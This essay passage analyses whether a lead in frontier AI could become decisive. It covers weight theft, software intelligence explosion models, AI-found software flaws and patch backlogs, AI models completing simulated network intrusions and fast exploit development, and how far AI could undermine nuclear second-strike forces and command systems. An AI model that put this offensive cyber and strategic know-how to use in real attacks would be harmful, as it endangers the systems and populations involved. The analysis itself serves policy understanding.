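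A leader can frustrate distillation by keeping its best system to itself, but theft of the model's weights (its trained parameters) would still work. The thief would not have to repeat the training, and its lag on that model would fall to almost nothing overnight. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five levels of security by the attacker that each could probably stop:

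1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers who spend only a modest effort on the target.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Most operations by states with leading hacking units.
5. The highest-priority operations of the most capable states.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, judged that no developer could yet reach its fifth security level, and that one would probably need its government's help to do so. The protections that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 were meant to stop criminals and most other attackers without state backing, but the company did not claim that they would stop a state that had singled it out. If that is still roughly true, secrecy protects a leader much better from law-abiding competitors than from a rival government.

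A stolen model is less useful to a thief with fewer computers. Suppose the leader can run a million copies of its best research model, and a thief with a tenth of the computing power can run 100,000. Their AI is equally good on the day of the theft, but the leader will build its next model sooner because it has more copies doing research. Theft removes a lead more completely than distillation does, but the thief may have to steal again a few months later.

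### When AI does the research

Epoch expects that within the next few years the leaders could widen the gap by running more of the best AIs on their own research, even if their advantage in computing power stayed the same. How much the gap could widen depends on whether the better AIs this research produces can speed up further research.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider a developer whose AI has taken over all its research while its stock of chips stays fixed. Progress then comes from software, meaning better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. The faster ideas become harder to find, the smaller r is.

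Each doubling of efficiency lets the developer run twice as much AI research on its chips. But each doubling also requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so it takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long. This factor is below 1 when r is above 1, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, diminishing returns outweigh the added research and progress slows, even though AI does all the research.

In the table, the first doubling takes four months. The last column compares the leader, when it completes its tenth doubling, with a follower that started the same path four months later.

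| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Leader's efficiency relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 5.4 months | 7.2 months | 9.8 months | 1.04 times |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 3.6 months | 3.2 months | 2.8 months | 6 times |
| 2 | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.4 months | about 110 times |

The follower is four months behind in every row. At r = 0.7 this hardly matters by the end, while at r = 2 the leader's software is about 110 times as efficient as the follower's. Whether a small head start becomes a large capability lead therefore depends heavily on r, which nobody knows well. Eth and Davidson compared past gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort in fields such as computer vision, and thought that r was probably above 1. But those gains came from human researchers whose computing power was also growing, so r may differ for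 AI researchers using a fixed stock of chips.

Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how large the acceleration might be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They let r start anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6, and made it fall as software approached its physical limits. They gave AI about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. They acknowledge that many of the inputs are guesses.

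Computing power may set a tighter limit, because researchers have to test their ideas, and companies already use most of their computing power for experiments. Suppose half the time in a research project goes to thinking and writing code, and half to waiting for experiments. If AI does the first half ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant thinking and coding would only double the pace. To speed research up fourfold, AI would also have to reduce the waiting, for example by choosing better experiments or running them on smaller models. Davidson thinks it could do much of this. If he is wrong, the developer with the most chips keeps its advantage, but no developer's research speeds up explosively.

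### What a speed-up would do to a four-month lead

At 15 index points a year, a four-month lead equals 5 points. Suppose the leader's research becomes four times as fast, so that the leader gains 60 points a year while the follower still gains 15. Over the next four months, the leader gains 20 points and the follower gains 5, so the lead grows from 5 points to 20.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes two ways of expressing such a gap in time. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which is what a clock-time lead means. They are equal while both sides improve at the same steady pace, but they separate once the leader speeds up:

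| Months after the speed-up | Lead in points | Backward-looking gap | Forward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 4 | 20 | 4 months | 16 months |
| 8 | 35 | 7 months | 28 months |
| 12 | 50 | 10 months | 40 months |

All the lags measured since 2023 show how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, because estimating how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level requires a forecast. Four months into the speed-up, an institute using the same methods would still report a four-month lag, although the follower would by then need 16 months to reach the leader's level at that point. The gap in points would have quadrupled, but only a tester with access to the leader's latest model could see that.

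The example assumes that the follower never speeds up. If the leader's research sped up once its AI reached a certain level of ability, the follower's AI would reach that level four months later. With enough chips, the follower could then gain 60 points a year too. The lead would stay at 20 points, four times its old size, but at the follower's new pace it would again equal four months.

A lead in time grows only if something keeps the follower from speeding up as much as the leader. A shortage of chips could do this by limiting how many AI researchers and experiments the follower can run. Secrecy could also do it, if the leader's method were hard to rediscover. In Kokotajlo's toy model, the lead in time shrinks as the pace of progress rises, because most new ideas are public and speed up both projects. An intelligence explosion inside one company would weaken that effect, since its AI researchers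 would produce ideas that nobody outside had seen. Rivals could still steal the model or sabotage the work.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

AI systems already do a growing part of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, though people still supervised the work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a steep rise.

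Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Even if Claude had done its 26% of the work instantly, the whole would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming the rest took as long as before. AI would have to do half of the work instantly to double the pace, and three quarters to produce the fourfold speed-up in the example. Eth and Davidson's condition applies only when people no longer slow the process down, so the lack of a doubling is not evidence that r is below 1.

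The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its newer models do much better on other measures. If he is right, AI may be taking over the parts of research that are easy to hand over while people still do the difficult parts. A company could then report a rising share of AI-led work for years without getting much faster. However, Naam's reading covers one company's tests over a short period, and results on real research tasks may be the last to improve.

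Epoch's index shows little sign of acceleration over the past year. It rose by 11.3 points between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier pace. AI research by AI has not visibly separated the leading companies either. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both use their own models heavily in research, were 0.3 points apart in June 2026.

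## Software flaws as a test of whether weaker systems use up the easy targets

A lead of a few months is worth less if other people have already secured whatever the leader could attack. Software offers the best test of whether this happens. AI systems of increasing strength have searched the same programs for security flaws, which are mistakes that let an attacker, for example, read a stranger's files, and the systems' developers have published the results. If weaker systems use up the easy targets, a stronger one should find little that they missed, and programmers should repair what it does find before an attacker can use it.

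### From discovery to repair

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) follows a flaw in the Chrome browser through five steps. Somebody finds the flaw, the security team confirms it and judges how serious it is, and a programmer writes a fix. Google then releases a new version, and the user restarts the browser to install it. An attacker can exploit the flaw until the user restarts. Google says it takes one or two days to get from confirmation to release, so much of the remaining danger comes from people who put off restarting.

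Most software takes longer to patch. An outsider who finds a flaw usually tells the program's maintainers privately and publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a serious flaw found by the company's Mythos Preview model takes two weeks to patch on average. Businesses then spend weeks testing the patch in case it breaks something else. The security vendor Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report and the installed patch, according to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026).

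Such delays can lengthen a leader's advantage. Suppose only the leader's AI can find a certain flaw, and defenders have to wait four months for a system that can find it too. If they then need three to five months to install a patch, the leader has seven to nine months to use the flaw.

A patch can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Google calls the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users' machines the "patch gap". The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. A new patch makes people who install it quickly safer, but it may leave those who install it late worse off for a time.

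### What AI systems found

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American military research agency DARPA, is the only one of these searches in which anyone knew how many flaws there were. For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of real software, and seven teams' AI systems had to find and patch them without human help. DARPA reports that the systems found 54 and patched 43, or 61% of those planted, in 45 minutes on average.

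The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 11. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 patches were for Java programs. The systems patched none of the six they found in C, a language that operating systems rely on heavily.

Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, also produced results in 2025. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* describes a first batch of 20 in widely used open-source programs, whose code anyone can read. Big Sleep also found a flaw in the database program SQLite that attackers were preparing to use. Techzine reports that Google's analysts had seen signs of the preparations but could not locate the flaw. A defender with a fairly weak AI therefore removed a target before anyone could exploit it, as the easy-targets argument predicts.

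The number of flaws found rose steeply in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, and within a month they found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Google fixed 1,072 security flaws in two versions of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. One flaw that Google's AI found had been in the browser for over 13 years.

### Flaws that earlier systems missed

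Firefox gives the clearest comparison between a weaker and a stronger model. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week search for flaws with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, searched the browser again a few weeks later with Mythos Preview, and *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (Mozilla, 2026) gives the results. Mozilla rates a flaw "high" if ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger it.

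| Search or release | Flaws | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150, April 2026 | 271 | 180 |
| All sources, fixed in Firefox 159, October 2026 | 167 | 108 |

Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had, although human experts and automated tools had been searching the browser for years. In the earlier example with 100 targets, a slightly stronger system could reach only five that weaker ones could not. The Firefox figures look very different, and they count against the idea that a weaker system leaves little for the next one to find.

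Mozilla also changed its tools between the two searches. It built software that ran many copies of a model at once, pointed each at a particular file and required proof that any suspected flaw was real. Mozilla credits both this software and the better models for the results, and says that even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of flaws with it. Opus 4.6 might have found many more of the 271 if Mozilla had run it for as long with the same tools.

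Searchers had not run out of Firefox flaws by the autumn. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* (2026) reports that Firefox 159, released two weeks after Firefox 158, fixed 167 flaws, 41 of which OpenAI had reported. Mozilla fixed 423 in all of April, or roughly 200 a fortnight, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. The rate in October was therefore a little below April's but still far above 2025's. About two thirds of the flaws were rated high in both April and October, so searchers were still finding serious ones.

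Mozilla nevertheless expects the supply of flaws to run out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* quotes its prediction that "we can finally find them all". Mozilla also said it had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher could not have found. If that holds, Mythos Preview searched faster and more cheaply but did not find a kind of flaw that nobody else could. A rival with a slightly weaker model could partly match it by searching for longer.

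One way to estimate how many flaws remain is to see how often two searchers find the same ones. Suppose two models search a program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the second model found half of the first model's flaws. It therefore probably found about half of all the flaws such models can find, which makes the total about 200. If only five are the same, the total is about 2,000.

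There are signs that separate searches find the same software flaws. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May 2026 that researchers with the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 18 cases in which someone had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. This suggests that models of similar strength can find only a limited number of flaws. But people who use the same tools do not search independently, so the overlap makes that number look smaller than it is. The overlap also does not show what next year's model will find.

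### Whether repairs keep up

Mozilla fixed all 271 of the flaws it announced, but more than 100 people worked on the code to keep up with the larger volume of reports. Open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic has used its models to search over 1,000 of these projects, and it publishes a running count of how many flaws it has reported and how many the maintainers have patched. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures as of May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

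| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Between these dates Anthropic sent maintainers about 21 reports a day, and the maintainers released about three patches a day. That is an improvement on the spring, when Tuskira counted 25 reports and 1.5 patches a day, but the backlog still tripled. These figures count every patch that maintainers have released, whether or not anyone has installed it.

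The 12% figure probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others have had only a few weeks to respond. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some describe flaws that do not exist. Reports of real flaws may also exaggerate the danger. Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, compared cases that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

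Garrity also found that Anthropic's headline count in September was 421 patched flaws, but its detailed list showed only 202. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures it would not explain. He also disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. These objections make the exact percentages unreliable, but Garrity and Schneier both think that maintainers have patched too little, which supports the main result.

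The first row of the table matters most for dominance. By November Anthropic had a list of nearly 33,000 possible flaws that it had not yet reported. Outside experts had confirmed 94% of the ones they checked, but even if only half of the rest are real, Anthropic knows of more than 16,000 flaws that the people responsible for the software may not know about. Anthropic says it doesn't have enough people to check and report them. A leader that wanted to attack could keep such a list for itself, and a thief could steal it.

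Repairs go much faster when the code's owner does the searching. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code. AI can also do more of the repair work. For most Chrome flaws, Google has AI systems write possible patches, criticise them and write the tests before a programmer reviews the result. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. The present backlog may therefore exist because AI has so far sped up discovery more than repair, and it could shrink as repair tools improve.

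Meanwhile, programmers keep adding flaws. Suppose new code adds 20 flaws a month to a program, and its makers remove a fifth of the remaining flaws every month. The number of flaws settles at 100, where the 20 removed each month equal the 20 added. If programmers start to write code with AI and add 40 flaws a month, the makers have to remove two fifths every month to stay at 100. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) warns that AI coding tools are adding to the backlog of security work. Google uses AI to check every change to Chrome, and in May it blocked more than 20 new flaws before they reached users.

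### How quickly a rival matched the leader

Mythos Preview's lead on AISI's tests was brief. In April 2026 it became the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. GLM-5.2 later did much worse on this test, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts by the start of May. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected. On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, with 71.4% against 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

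A newer version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview later completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10 in the same round of results. This difference is weak evidence of a lead, because with so few attempts, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. AISI's second simulation, of an industrial control system, provides stronger evidence. The newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

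Both simulated networks are small and have nobody defending them, and AISI gives the model a way in at the start. The results therefore show what a model could do to a poorly protected organisation after a break-in, but are much weaker evidence of what it could do to a bank or an army.

A near-peer thus appeared within about a month, while most software takes several months to patch. Anthropic had only weeks in which it alone could have used the flaws Mythos Preview found, which for the easy-targets argument is reassuring about the leader's power. But the timing is worrying for everyone's safety, because maintainers had patched only a small fraction of those flaws when GPT-5.5 made a second company able to find them.

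### Whether attack or defence gains more

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, thinks the technology favours defenders if they can patch flaws and get the patches to users quickly. Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search a program for flaws before they release it, and they can remove a whole class of flaws at once. Mozilla had earlier redesigned part of Firefox to block one route out of the browser's protected area, and its logs show that the models tried that route many times and failed. Defenders can make this kind of redesign without first finding each flaw, so it can protect against an AI stronger than their own.

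Attackers also need more than one flaw to get through a well-built browser, because it has several layers of protection. Suppose there are three layers, and an AI has an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each. It would get through all three 0.1% of the time. A stronger AI with a 30% chance per layer would get through 2.7% of the time. The layers protect against both AIs, but they turn a threefold advantage at each layer into a 27-fold advantage overall. They could therefore make a small capability lead more valuable, provided the leader's chance of success was high enough to be useful.

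Large companies with their own engineers are most likely to benefit from these defences. Even before Mythos Preview, attackers seemed to be moving towards easier targets. Google counted 90 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, within the usual range of 60 to 100 a year. Attacks on browsers fell to the lowest level Google had recorded, while attacks on business technology rose to a record 48% of the total.

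### What stays exposed

Many owners take far longer than four months to install a patch. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes an American health official who put the average in health care at 491 days. Companies also build products from other people's components and may not know which components a product contains. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) cites a study in which companies took 358 days to fix half of the known flaws in such components. At that pace, about four fifths of the flaws would still be open after four months, and fixing 90% would take more than three years.

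Some patches never reach the people who need them. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that maintainers have fixed in the latest code but not in the versions people use. Old machines can also miss out on patches. Firefox 159 doesn't run on Windows 8.1 or earlier, and Mozilla plans to support an older version for those users only until March 2027. Industrial controllers and weapons can stay in service much longer than laptops, and their owners may be unable to switch them off for an update. American defence officials have found flaws in old weapon systems, logistics networks and infrastructure.

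Attackers can also deceive people instead of exploiting software. At one of Anthropic's partner banks, somebody broke into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. Mythos Preview helped the bank stop the transfer. Better code would not have removed this target, because the attacker was relying on a bank employee to believe the calls.

### Military and political targets

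Software is unusually easy to defend in that a single patch can protect every copy of a program, whereas an army that finds a weakness in its air defences may have to build new equipment and train people at every site. A software maker can also rerun an attack after the repair to check that it fails, but a government has no similar way to test whether its army would win a war.

Mozilla can hope to find every flaw in Firefox because the code is finite and Mozilla has all of it. An army's weaknesses depend partly on what its enemy decides to do, and a new weapon can create new ones. Political targets are even more changeable, since an official who resists one offer or threat may give in to the next. Better software security would still help armies and governments, which depend on computers, but it would not remove these other weaknesses.

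The Firefox result also depended on the leader's choices. The strongest model, rather than the weaker models, cleared most of those flaws because Anthropic gave Mozilla access and kept the model from the public while its partners made repairs. A developer or government that wanted to dominate its rivals would have every reason to keep the weaknesses it found secret. If it discovered how to track their submarines, for example, it would not warn them and give them time to fix the problem.

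## How large a lead would be needed against a nuclear-armed rival

A government that secretly learned how to track a rival's submarines would still have to decide whether it was far enough ahead to use the discovery. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number levels of AI capability and think that there may be no level that gives a decisive strategic advantage over the level just below it. A country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect a race to AGI to have a single winner seem to assume that AI at some level would give a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI, including those only one level behind.

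If they are right, the number of levels a leader can climb during its lead matters. Suppose dominance takes a gap of 15 levels. A leader that climbs one level a month would need a 15-month lead, so a four-month lead would fall far short. At four levels a month, a four-month lead would create a gap of 16 levels, which is just enough. Nobody has a real scale of this kind, and the necessary gap may vary.

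Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of months could be enough. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed over 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He estimates that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive. This roughly fits the pace he expects, since 20 to 30 years of progress would take two or three years at ten times the usual rate.

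By the same arithmetic, a four-month lead equals only about three years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's claim about "mere months" therefore depends on a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI could go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman within months. Aschenbrenner could agree with Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum that dominance requires a wide gap in capability, but they differ on how likely a few months' lead is to produce one.

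The Gulf War was also an easier case because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Even so, Saddam Hussein ruled for another 12 years after his army collapsed following 100 hours of ground fighting. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage its weapons, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each of its missiles. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow this down.

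### What the leader would have to defeat

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. As long as a rival has this ability, attacking first is suicidal. Horowitz (2026) argues that AI's effect on stability between nuclear powers will fundamentally depend on second-strike capabilities.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that deterrence will probably survive AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they said that contests between nuclear powers depend less on wealth or weapons than on which side is willing to take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's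 economic power. Yet the United States can't force either country to give up something it considers vital, such as its territory or the survival of its regime. A leader in AI whose only advantage was great wealth would face the same limit.

To escape nuclear retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the rival's whole arsenal in one attack (strategists call this a "splendid first strike"), cut the links between the rival's government and its weapons, shoot down whatever the rival launched, or combine these methods.

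Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He lists six things an attacker must do at once: keep the victim from launching while the attack is in the air, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, stop any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. He argues that expense, not physics, has made this impossible so far, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. In a longer version of the paper, he equates a decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disarm every other nuclear state without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

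### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to destroy. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies search for them mainly by sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same moment.

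AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites. In some conditions a moving submarine leaves a wake that satellite radar can detect, and lasers could find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface, though only in clear weather. According to Pimpale, neither method can follow a submarine continuously, so the leader would also need a large fleet of underwater drones.

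If each drone could detect a submarine five miles away, it would cover about 79 square miles, and the leader would need almost 130,000 drones to watch ten million square miles of ocean at once. Ukraine already makes far more drones than that, eight million a year according to Small Wars Journal, but most are small, cheap aircraft. Ocean drones would have to work for months and report without being detected. Most current ones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. If the rival made its submarines quiet enough to halve the detection distance, the leader would need four times as many drones.

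The fleet and the satellites would take years to build at today's pace. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its own radar constellation in 2028. Rivals would see much of the construction and could respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China also keep their submarines fairly close to home, where they can guard them. A rival with AI nearly as strong as the leader's can also test detection methods on its own submarines and fix whatever gives them away, while the leader has to guess which methods will work on them.

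The researcher Tom Stefanick, who has studied such contests between hiders and finders, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But navies sometimes fall behind. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than its own and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

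Mobile launchers, large trucks that carry nuclear missiles, look more vulnerable to AI. Russia and China rely on them, and hide them under bridges, in tunnels and beneath netting. Radar satellites can take images through cloud and darkness, and the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. AI could search this material quickly, without the United States having to build anything visible.

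An attacker must also hit the launcher before it moves away. If the attacker last saw the launcher 30 minutes before the warhead arrives, and the launcher averages 30 miles an hour, it could be anywhere within 15 miles, an area of about 700 square miles. Doubling the launcher's speed would quadruple that area. A missile fired on a low path from a nearby submarine could arrive in ten minutes, which would reduce the 700 square miles to about 80.

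Many of the countermeasures are simple. A rival can put nets over roads, build decoy trucks or, in a crisis, attack the satellites. None of these requires advanced AI, so even a large lead in AI might not overcome them. The danger is greatest if the rival doesn't know it needs to act.

### Disabling command systems

Cyberattack requires the least new hardware, so a short lead matters more for it than for the search for submarines. An attacker might disable early-warning satellites and radars, or block the orders to retaliate. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible of the ways AI might threaten command systems, and the hardest to assess.

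Nuclear command systems have many backups. The American network has more than 150 components. Some states have bunkers 700 metres underground, which would probably survive a direct nuclear hit however well an AI aimed it. Retaliation may not require an order at the time. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, to open if they conclude that the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

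An attacker would have to stay inside the rival's networks undetected for a long time, because discovery could start a war. It also couldn't test its software on the real systems. A successful attack might therefore cause a delay of just minutes or hours, which would help only if the attacker could find and destroy the weapons in that time. Pimpale also thinks outright hacking of early-warning systems is unlikely, but expects that AI could confuse or slow them.

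A rival whose AI is nearly as strong can use it to search its own software for flaws, as Mozilla did with Firefox. But military systems are hard to update, so the rival might remain vulnerable for months after its AI had found a flaw. The rival could shorten the chain of command or let junior officers launch missiles, but that would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

### Missile defence and drones

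Missile defence would let a leader tolerate an imperfect first strike. It has to detect a launch, track possibly hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them all within half an hour. Winter-Levy cites an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

Aschenbrenner cites Iran's missile attack on Israel as evidence that defence can work. Iran fired 300 missiles, and Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of them. Even at that rate, three missiles would get through, and each could destroy a city if it carried a nuclear warhead. Defending a continent against long-range missiles is also much harder than defending a small country against slower ones.

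Pimpale relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defender has it instead. But if each missile releases ten cheap decoys that the leader's sensors can't distinguish from the warhead, the leader needs 11 interceptors per missile, at a total of $1.1 million, and the attacker regains a slight advantage. Better AI could help the sensors tell warheads from decoys, though a rival could disguise its missile tests to mislead the AI.

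Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile before it releases its decoys. But at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth, which is one reason Pimpale's plan involves tens of thousands. A rival could also avoid the interceptors altogether. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can reportedly travel thousands of miles, and a state could smuggle a bomb into an enemy's territory in advance.

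A leader might be able to mass-produce enough drones to attack a rival's nuclear forces, since American industry could make hundreds of millions of them without AGI, according to Small Wars Journal. But it would still have to get them close to their targets. A drone the size of a mouse can't carry enough energy to cross a continent, so something larger would have to bring it near a launcher or silo unnoticed. Ukraine showed that this is possible on a small scale when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields. Guards, nets and the rival's own drones could protect many sites, and drones waiting on land couldn't reach a submarine at sea.

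All these methods extend existing techniques, but a superintelligence might invent something else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that people who ask whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter for a 2025 RAND collection, argues that even superintelligence would struggle against countermeasures, and asks how anyone can usefully define something we can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. This is a fair reason not to rule out a surprise, but it gives no way to estimate how large a lead would produce one.

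### How certain the leader would have to be

A strike that destroys nearly all of a rival's arsenal can still leave the attacker with terrible losses. Suppose the rival has 300 deliverable warheads. The table shows the average number that would reach the leader's territory after a first strike, at different levels of missile defence.

| Share the first strike destroys | No defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
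|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 95% | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 99% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

On average, two mediocre systems can together do as well as one excellent one, which supports Pimpale's case for working on all six requirements at once. But the worst outcomes can be much worse than the average. If one submarine escaped with 100 warheads, a defence that stopped 90% of them would let ten through.

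Strategists disagree about whether such reductions matter. Most academics who study the subject think that if even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the war would be so destructive that the attacker would gain nothing. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, the leading side might not need a perfect strike. If both sides believed it would lose far less in a war, its threats would carry more weight and it would need a smaller lead in capability.

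However, the leader couldn't rehearse the attack. A president would have to stake the country on an AI's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, similarly concludes that a large technological lead would probably make a disarming strike possible, but that success wouldn't be certain enough to justify the risk.

AI may also make certainty harder to reach. Edward Geist of RAND argues that states could use it to improve military deception, and that some of the search problems may be computationally intractable even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as the second claim. Another RAND paper, cited by Amadori and colleagues, mentions "fog-of-war machines" that make battlefield information untrustworthy. A near-peer is well placed to build these because its AI could predict what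 would fool a system only slightly better than itself.

The nuclear taboo might restrain a leader less than it used to. Cold War plans would have killed tens of millions of people, largely through fallout. Pimpale argues that very accurate missiles with small warheads could reduce the toll to tens of thousands. This would weaken the moral objection to a first strike, but it would not make the attacker any more likely to find every submarine.

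### How quickly AI becomes military power

A lead in AI may end before an army can use it. The political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe (2023) argue that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses throughout an economy, change warfare broadly but after a long delay, and favour countries whose industries have adopted them widely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take this to imply that a lead in AI is unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance, because strength still depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. On this account, a country with slightly weaker AI and better factories could be the stronger military power.

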